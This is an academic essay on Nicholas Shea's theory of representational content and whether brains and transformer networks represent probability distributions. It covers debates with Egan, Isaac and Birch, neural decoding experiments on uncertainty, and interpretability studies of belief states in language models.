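Shea's 2018 book applies the same idea to systems with many internal parts. An output is a task function if the system produces it robustly, across a range of inputs and circumstances, and if natural selection, learning or its contribution to the organism's survival has stabilised it. Deliberate design can take the place of stabilisation. A component represents a condition if it carries what he calls unmediated explanatory information about that condition, meaning correlational information that plays an unmediated role in explaining how the system performs its task functions by carrying out an algorithm.

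Shea uses the word "unmediated" to deal with an old puzzle about frogs. Some cells in a frog's visual system fire when a small dark thing moves past, and the frog shoots out its tongue. The firing correlates with small dark things, flies and nutritious flying objects. Shea takes the content to be "nutritious flying object" because we can explain the frog's survival in terms of nutritious objects without adding, as we would have to for small dark things, that most of them are nutritious.

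Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, replies that all three correlations are equally objective. Flies cause the cells to fire, and so do small dark things. In her view, theorists single out the nutritious object because they have already described the task as getting food, and so find an explanation that cites it simpler and more transparent. She concludes that content depends on our interests and is a convenient gloss on a mechanism we could explain without it.

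Shea answers by restating the condition in terms of causes. His test concerns what stabilises the behaviour, whereas Egan's examples concern what makes the cells fire. When a rat sets off from a certain place in a maze and finds food, the firing of a cell in its hippocampus may have correlated both with being at that place and with a black dot on the floor there. The rat's location, unlike the dot, helps to explain why its route led to food, and hence why learning reinforced the route. Similarly, he says, a fly's being black does not cause a frog to survive.

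That last claim is too hasty as stated. If the fly hadn't been dark, the frog might not have snapped at it and would have gone hungry, so the colour is one of the causes of the meal. The reply works better if we hold the behaviour fixed. Given that the tongue strikes, a white fly would feed the frog just as well, while a black pellet wouldn't feed it at all. This test doesn't depend on which explanations anyone prefers. It doesn't distinguish "fly" from "nutritious flying object", but Shea accepts some indeterminacy there.

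Components further from the behaviour need another condition. Shea's example is a system that uses surface colour and local motion to work out which way an object is moving. Learning reinforces the system's reaching because the object was moving that way, and the colours play no direct part in the reward. They count as content because they help to explain how the later component comes to correlate with the object's motion. The internal steps parallel conditions in the world that together make that motion more likely. MT plays a similar role in the monkey.

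The restatement also changes the 2014 argument, in which Shea chose contents by their role in explaining the animal's rewards. He now says that he fixes content by looking at how the behaviour was stabilised and which conditions helped to stabilise it, rather than by asking which assignment best explains the behaviour. This makes the account less vulnerable to Egan's charge, though it requires more knowledge of an animal's history than most recordings provide.

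Egan claims that content is dispensable. Shea replies that we can't tell from correlations alone which of the outcomes a system reliably produces are successes. Egan could accept this and cite the history of stabilisation directly, without calling anything content. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, report that her 2025 book still combines a pragmatic view of content with realism about vehicles. Heemskerk, in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, defends the explanatory role of content against her.

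### Defences of information, and Birch's alternative

Isaac (2017), in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, could accept every correlation on Shea's list and deny that the list poses a problem. He defends Skyrms's vector as a complete account of natural meaning, the sense in which dark clouds mean rain. The vector has an entry for every event whose probability a signal might change, and it exists whether or not any organism uses it. On this view, smoke means fire, danger and poor visibility at once. By the same reasoning, a pattern in LIP would mean the light on the retina, the upcoming eye movement and everything else it correlates with.

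Isaac offers some evidence that such vectors capture meaning. In 2007 John Bullinaria and Joseph Levy built such vectors for words from how often other words occur nearby, and tested them on tasks such as picking synonyms. The best-performing version replaced all the negative entries with zeros, while the unmodified version did worst of all the representations they considered. Isaac attributes this to limited data. Still, the negative entries are for events that a signal makes less likely, and Skyrms's vector is supposed to record those events too.

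Isaac does not count smoke without fire as an error, because the smoke did make fire more probable. He suggests that true error might arise if the underlying probabilities changed over time, so that a signal's vector no longer matched the world. This notion of meaning is coherent, but Beck and colleagues could not use it to choose between the one-value and probabilistic readings of LIP activity. If LIP activity means everything it correlates with, both readings are correct.

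Skyrms and Barrett let shared interests help fix propositional content. They derive that content from the equilibrium that sender and receiver reach, or approach, where their interests coincide. In doing so, they concede much of what Shea wanted. They also work out the functional content of the firefly's mating flash and get the same answer as on their own account.

Birch proposes that a signal's propositional content is the information it would carry at the nearest separating equilibrium, a stable arrangement in which each state has its own signal. He illustrates this with a game in which needy animals always beg for help and healthy ones sometimes do. In the nearest separating equilibrium, only needy animals beg, so begging means "I am needy" and a healthy animal that begs sends a false signal. Content also depends on payoffs in this account, because they determine which equilibria exist.

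The proposals conflict in odd cases. Skyrms and Barrett describe a game in which the sender uses one signal only in state 3, and rarely even then, but in the nearest separating equilibrium that signal goes with state 2. Birch's account seems to imply that the signal means "state 2", although no sender has ever used it in that state. Skyrms and Barrett say it means "state 3", as do Shea and colleagues.

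Birch himself raises the harder problem of how to divide the world into states. If leopards and cheetahs are two states, the vervets' leopard call falls short of a separating equilibrium, but if "large cat" is a single state, the monkeys may already have reached one. Birch has no solution and notes that every informational theory faces the problem.

His account also fits LIP poorly, because a separating equilibrium removes all uncertainty about the state. The nearest such equilibrium for the monkey would presumably have a different firing pattern for each direction of motion, and each pattern would mean that the dots were certainly moving in that direction. This is close to the one-value reading that Beck and colleagues argued against.

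## Testing for probabilistic content in brains and artificial networks

Behaviour can match Bayes' rule even if nothing in the brain computes with probabilities. For example, drivers tend to speed up in fog, and the expectation of slow movement that may explain the low-contrast illusion would also explain this. Gross points out in *Probabilistic Representations in Perception* that this explanation describes what the system concludes, not how it gets there. Many proposed methods for approximating Bayes' rule use random transitions between states that don't represent probabilities.

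A rule of thumb can even give exactly the Bayesian answer. Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024), in *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer*, imagine someone judging the speed of an approaching car. She has a measurement, she knows how fast cars usually go on this road, and she has a number $a$ that goes up as her measurement gets less certain. She might use:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{a}{1+a}\,(\text{usual speed}) + \frac{1}{1+a}\,(\text{measurement})$$

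This is the inverse-variance rule again, for a prior with a variance of 1 and measurement noise with a variance of $a$. But she could have come up with it without thinking about probability. A theorem that Abraham Wald published in 1947 implies that this problem is general. Roughly, if no other decision rule does better than yours in every situation, then yours is the one you would get from Bayes' rule under some set of assumptions. So a researcher who is free to choose the assumptions can describe almost any sensible behaviour as Bayesian.

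### Decoding uncertainty from visual cortex

Better evidence would come from a state between the eye and the response that tracks uncertainty from trial to trial. In 2015 Ruben van Bergen and colleagues scanned people's brains while they viewed striped patches and reported the orientation of the stripes. From each trial's activity in early visual cortex, they decoded a likelihood function over all possible orientations. They had to assume a probabilistic population code and make further assumptions about how such a code shows up in a scanner.

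People's reports varied less on trials where the decoded function was narrow. Where it was wide, they showed more of a common bias to judge stripes just off vertical or horizontal as more tilted than they are. The link between width and variability held even among trials with the same orientation, so it can't just be that some orientations are harder to judge.

Edgar Walker and colleagues, who published in 2020, used electrodes in macaques and a task in which the right answer depends on how uncertain the animal is. The monkeys saw a drifting grating from one of two classes. Both classes had the same average orientation, but one was more spread out. The best policy is to choose the narrow class whenever the grating seems close enough to the average, and how close is close enough depends on the noise. If the classes have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and are equally common,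 and the monkey's measurement has noise $\sigma$, the cut-off distance $k$ satisfies:

$$k^2 = \frac{\ln\dfrac{\sigma_2^2+\sigma^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma^2}}{\dfrac{1}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma^2}-\dfrac{1}{\sigma_2^2+\sigma^2}}$$

If the two classes have standard deviations of 3 and 15 degrees, the best cut-off is 5.5 degrees for a monkey with no noise and 13.4 degrees for one whose noise has a standard deviation of 10 degrees. A monkey that kept only its best guess about the orientation couldn't adjust its cut-off in this way.

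Walker and colleagues trained a deep neural network on 80 per cent of the recordings and used it to decode likelihood functions from the rest, which let them assume less about the neural code. A model that used the full shape of the function did better than one that used only a single estimate.

Researchers have since applied similar decoding to moving stimuli. *Motion direction is represented as a bimodal probability distribution in the human visual cortex* (2023) describes decoded distributions with two peaks, which a single value with an error bar would summarise badly. The decoded uncertainty again predicted how much people's answers varied when the stimulus stayed the same.

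### Sensitivity without representation

Block (2018), in *If perception is probabilistic, why doesn't it seem probabilistic?*, doubts that any of this requires probabilistic representations. He observes that a vertical bar excites neurons that prefer a 30-degree tilt, yet it doesn't look at all tilted. Gross replies that this is puzzling only if one mistakes each neuron's firing rate for the probability of its preferred orientation.

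Block expects this reply. He accepts that a neuroscientist can decode a whole population, but says "there is no inner eye that looks at populations", and he knows of no mechanism in the brain that does the combining. He therefore treats the likelihoods as useful fictions and prefers a model in which non-probabilistic representations of different orientations compete until one wins. Gross answers that a competition spread over many neurons also needs a combining mechanism. Gross adds that if degrees of competition enter into the same computations as the probabilities did, Block's model differs from the probabilistic one only in name, and that if they enter into different computations, Block has to say what these are before anyone can compare the two models with the data.

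Block has a better argument, which Gross calls the mere sensitivity challenge. In 2016 Efrat Dener and colleagues reported that pea plants grow their roots differently depending on how variable the nutrients are in each patch of soil. It would be very controversial to conclude that the plants represent variability, so we need some further reason to conclude that visual cortex represents uncertainty. Finding an intermediate state doesn't provide one, because a plant might have such a state too, and the state might merely carry the information without representing it.

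Gross answers that the states in visual cortex plausibly meet the condition in Shea's 2018 book. They carry information about probabilities, later stages use it, and that use helps to explain why learning or evolution kept the arrangement. The last claim is the least secure, because both experiments measured a link with behaviour in the laboratory and neither traced what had stabilised the processing. A pea plant might also meet the condition, if some internal state steered its roots towards better soil. Someone with Block's intuitions could take that as a reason to reject the condition. Gross replies that they would then need to give another account of representation on which the visual states do not qualify.

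### Content or manner of representation

Gross raises a difficulty for Shea. Believing that there is a 70 per cent chance that it is cold is different from being 70 per cent confident that it is cold. In the first case the probability is part of the content, and the believer needs the concept of probability. In the second the content is just that it is cold, and the probability belongs to the manner of representation. Young children and some animals may have degrees of confidence without any beliefs about probabilities. Perhaps the probabilities in perception are like that too, in which case Shea is wrong to put them in the content. Block distinguishes probabilistic representation from representation of probabilities, and says that his paper is only about probabilistic representation.

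Shea admits in his reply that he can't settle the matter, but suggests a test. Probabilities belong to the content if the match between the represented distribution and the actual one systematically explains success and failure, and to the manner if it doesn't.

In his example, a state $R$ occurs when objects move in the centre of the visual field. While learning was stabilising the animal's behaviour, the speeds of these objects had a mean of 100 degrees per second and a standard deviation of 10, so that distribution is $R$'s content. Then the environment changes, and the actual mean and standard deviation become 95 and 15. Shea says that the distance between the two distributions should explain how often the behaviour now goes wrong, or by how much. He gives no figure, but one measure he mentions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For an actual normal distribution $P$ and a represented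 one $Q$, it is:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\ln\frac{\sigma_Q}{\sigma_P}+\frac{\sigma_P^2+(\mu_P-\mu_Q)^2}{2\sigma_Q^2}-\frac12$$

With Shea's numbers, the mismatch is about 0.34 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the mean alone had changed, it would have been 0.125 nats, so most of the mismatch comes from the spread.

Suppose that the animal prepares for any speed within two represented standard deviations of the represented mean, or 80 to 120 degrees per second. It used to fail about 5 per cent of the time and now fails about 21 per cent of the time. A change in the mean alone would have raised failures only to 7 per cent, so a theorist who took $R$ to represent only the single value 100 could not explain most of the increase.

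Mismatches of this sort seem to occur in people. *Humans use underestimates of auditory spatial and temporal uncertainty for perceptual inference* reports that people treat their hearing as more precise than it is. Suppose someone's hearing and sight are equally noisy, but she takes her hearing to have half its real standard deviation. The inverse-variance rule then gives sound a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the variance of her combined estimate is 36 per cent higher than it would be with equal weights.

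It is less clear that the test separates content from manner. We can explain the listener's errors equally well by saying that she represents a plain location with too much confidence. Well-calibrated confidence is useful to almost anyone who acts on it, so under this test nearly all useful confidence may count as part of the content. Shea notes that Bayesian rules for updating confidence don't require it to match probabilities in the world, but a match can explain success even if no rule requires it.

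Shea also suggests that if one representation attached different probabilities to an object's colour and its motion, this would favour treating the probabilities as part of its content. Gross agrees, but knows of no clear case. A system might also distinguish two sorts of probability. It could start by giving six options equal chances while being very unsure of those chances, then become confident after many samples that each is one in six. The chances would then look like part of the content, and the confidence like part of the manner of representing it. But Shea says the confidence could be further content, about the system's own state.

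Shea concedes that the distinction may not apply to non-conceptual states, or may not settle how to classify them. We can ask whether a thinker is using a concept of probability, but with a pattern of firing, any computation over probabilistic contents can perhaps be redescribed as one over plain contents held with varying confidence. This weakens the 2014 paper's support for Skyrms's claim about probabilistic contents. It weakens the case against information alone much less, because manner depends on how a system uses a state, which correlations don't determine either.

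### Changing the source and changing the task

Lippl and colleagues cite Shea's 2014 paper alongside other views on which a representation is probabilistic because of its role in computation. They think such views need further constraints, since any computation counts as probabilistic inference under suitable assumptions. They propose two experimental tests.

The first is source invariance. If a monkey is less sure of a grating's orientation when contrast is low, neurons that seem to encode uncertainty may only encode contrast. Walker and colleagues tried to rule this out by looking at trials with the same contrast, but the neurons might still have encoded the monkey's own estimate of contrast, which varies from trial to trial. Lippl and colleagues propose producing the same uncertainty in several ways, such as by low contrast, darkness or a change in the width of the stripes. Neurons that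 encode uncertainty should respond alike in all these cases, and it should be hard to tell from their activity what caused the uncertainty. They should also respond to uncertainty about only one feature, such as orientation, and not to uncertainty about others, such as colour.

Some results support this. In macaque visual cortex, fluctuations in the strength of a neuron's response grow with uncertainty about orientation, by roughly the same amount whichever of two manipulations causes the uncertainty. In people, *Contrast-related uncertainty is represented probabilistically in visual cortical activity* applied van Bergen's type of analysis to gratings at 1, 5 and 10 per cent contrast. The decoded uncertainty was greater at lower contrast and predicted behaviour, as it had when the uncertainty came from noise in the brain. This shows that one method works for two sources of uncertainty, which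 is a weaker result than showing that the activity doesn't reveal the source.

Their other test, probabilistic transfer, limits researchers' freedom to choose assumptions. Researchers use one task to infer what assumptions a subject would have to be making if she were using probabilities, then hold those assumptions fixed to predict her behaviour on a second task. For example, people might first judge the tilt of a grating, with the option of taking a small, safe reward when unsure. In the second task, this option disappears and one answer pays more than the other. People learn the new payoffs under a narrow range of viewing conditions and then face the full range. Someone who represents probabilities can work out the expected payoffs at once, but someone using a rule of thumb for the old task would not be expected to get them right.

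The predictions can be quite exact. Suppose the payoff is the square of a quantity $x$, and the subject has learned this only from cases where she was certain of $x$. If she is later uncertain about $x$, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, she should expect a payoff of $\mu^2+\sigma^2$ according to probability theory. With a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, that is 10, whereas squaring her best guess gives 9.

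Lippl and colleagues cite experiments from 2005 and 2008 as evidence that people pass tests of this type, but they are unsure whether Ma's population code would make this possible. In sampling codes and distributed distributional codes, expected values are weighted sums, so a weighting that a later stage learned at one level of uncertainty would work at others. A network using a probabilistic population code can learn to compute expected values, but it isn't clear that what it learned would work at other levels of uncertainty. In the 2009 experiment that Shea discusses, Roozbeh Kiani and Michael Shadlen gave monkeys a safe option in a moving-dots task and found that neurons in parietal cortex, where LIP is, tracked how unsure the animals were. But the monkeys had learned to use that option, so they weren't transferring what they had learned to a new task.

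On Shea's account, failure to transfer to a new task wouldn't by itself show that a state lacked probabilistic content, because content depends on the tasks that stabilised the system, and an animal may have had only one such task. Successful transfer is better understood as evidence that later stages use a distribution and not a shortcut.

### Belief states in transformers

Shea's 2014 paper does not discuss artificial networks. In *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (2007), he argued that the vehicles of content in some networks are clusters of activation vectors in a hidden layer (one between input and output). The clusters explain how a trained network can classify new samples, whose activation vectors fall into them. In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (2023), he argued that a basic deep network has a large set of dispositions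 suited to particular contents, unlike a rule of logic, which works for any content. Neither paper addresses whether an activation vector can represent a probability distribution. Applying his theory to the networks below is therefore an extension that he has not argued for.

The clearest case comes from Adam Shai and colleagues, who in 2024 published *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*. Transformers are the networks behind current language models, and they learn to predict the next symbol in a sequence. Shai and colleagues trained small ones on sequences from hidden Markov models, which are machines that move at random among unseen states and emit a symbol at each step. An observer who knows how the machine works can keep a probability distribution over its states, called a belief state. If $b$ is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities,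 and $T^{(x)}$ lists the probabilities of emitting symbol $x$ while moving from each state to each other state, then Bayes' rule gives the next belief state:

$$b' = \frac{b\,T^{(x)}}{b\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}$$

Here $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the probabilities sum to one. For example, a machine might have two states, A and B, emit a 1 with probability 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B, and switch state after 10 per cent of symbols. An observer who starts at even odds and sees a 1 should assign probability 0.8 to the machine having been in A. Allowing for a switch, the probability that it is in A now is 0.74. After a second 1, this rises to 0.84.

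Shai and colleagues recovered the ideal observer's belief state from the transformers' activation vectors with one linear map, even though the transformers never saw the hidden states. For one machine with three states, the possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle, and the decoded points reproduced it. The map gives the probabilities themselves, not their logarithms, so this case fits Shea's standard of linear decodability better than his own example from LIP. But every position in the triangle stands for a different distribution, so the vehicles aren't the clusters of his 2007 paper.

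Decoding alone doesn't settle which of several possible contents a vector has. In the two-state machine, the probability that the next symbol is a 1 is 0.2 plus 0.6 times the probability of A, so any vector that encodes one encodes the other. Shai and colleagues also used a process in which the probability of the next symbol doesn't determine an observer's belief state. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ, and then starts again. Before either random bit, an observer should expect a 1 half the time, but her belief states at those two points differ because they lead to different expectations about later symbols. The researchers could recover such distinctions by combining activation vectors from several layers. So the network carried information beyond its prediction of the next symbol, though the decoding didn't show what the network did with it.

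*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), by Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues, explains how attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier symbols, builds these vectors. Attention performs a restricted form of Bayesian updating on many symbols in parallel, and the paper's theory predicted much of the detail. Shea's condition requires an algorithm of this sort, like the one in Beck's model, which explained what LIP achieves by adding up spikes.

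The other paper, *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), by Shai and colleagues, concerns worlds with several independent parts. With five parts of three states each, a joint distribution over all 243 combinations needs 242 numbers, while five separate distributions need only ten. The transformers tended to learn the separate distributions and to represent them in different directions of the same activation vector. This looks like a case of one state carrying several distributions about different things, which Gross couldn't find in perception. By Shea's criterion, this result favours treating the probabilities as part of the content, provided that the whole activation vector counts as one representation.

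Interventions can show whether a network uses what a researcher decodes. The researcher changes the activation vector so that it encodes a different distribution, and checks whether the output changes to match. Raphaël Sarfati and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, did this in *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), with a Llama language model that was given numbers drawn from a normal distribution and had to continue the series. The model's estimates of the mean and standard deviation lay along curved surfaces in its activation space. Moving the vector in a straight line often took it off the surface and changed both estimates, while moving it along the surface changed the intended one with less effect on the other. *belief manifolds and how to steer along them*, a LessWrong post, describes a reproduction of this work. A failed intervention may therefore mean only that the researcher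 pushed the network into a state it never normally enters. A successful one shows that the state affects the output, but can't distinguish between contents that predict the same output.

Shea would look to training for that choice. Training adjusts a network's weights to improve its predictions, so internal arrangements that help it predict persist for that reason. Juice stabilised the monkeys' processing in a similar way, and training seems to meet Shea's requirement as long as the network predicts well over a range of sequences. Training gives the network the task of predicting symbols. Belief states over the hidden machine could then count as content in the way that MT's evidence about motion does, as intermediate steps that explain how the network reaches a correct prediction.

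Two machines with different hidden states can produce the same sequences with the same probabilities. When the belief states of one are a linear function of the other's, a linear map will recover both, so decoding can't show which machine the network represents. Shea's causal version of the condition gives some reason to prefer the machine that produced the training data. His match test applies well to the predictions. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the symbol that came next, and its average excess over the unavoidable minimum is exactly the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the actual distribution from the predicted one. The link is looser for the hidden states, since different belief states can give the same next prediction. The test for hidden states would be to alter the machine after training and see whether errors in the decoded belief state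 explain the network's later mistakes.

What training stabilises is harder to identify in a language model that learns from human text. The model is first trained to predict words, so a distribution in it could be about tomorrow's weather, for example, only if it helped with that task. It could help, because facts about the world partly explain why people write what they do. But a distribution over what people are likely to write about the weather would often help just as much. Later training that scores a model on whether its program runs, or whether it completes a task, depends on outcomes beyond the text, so Shea's account then has more basis for attributing content about the world.
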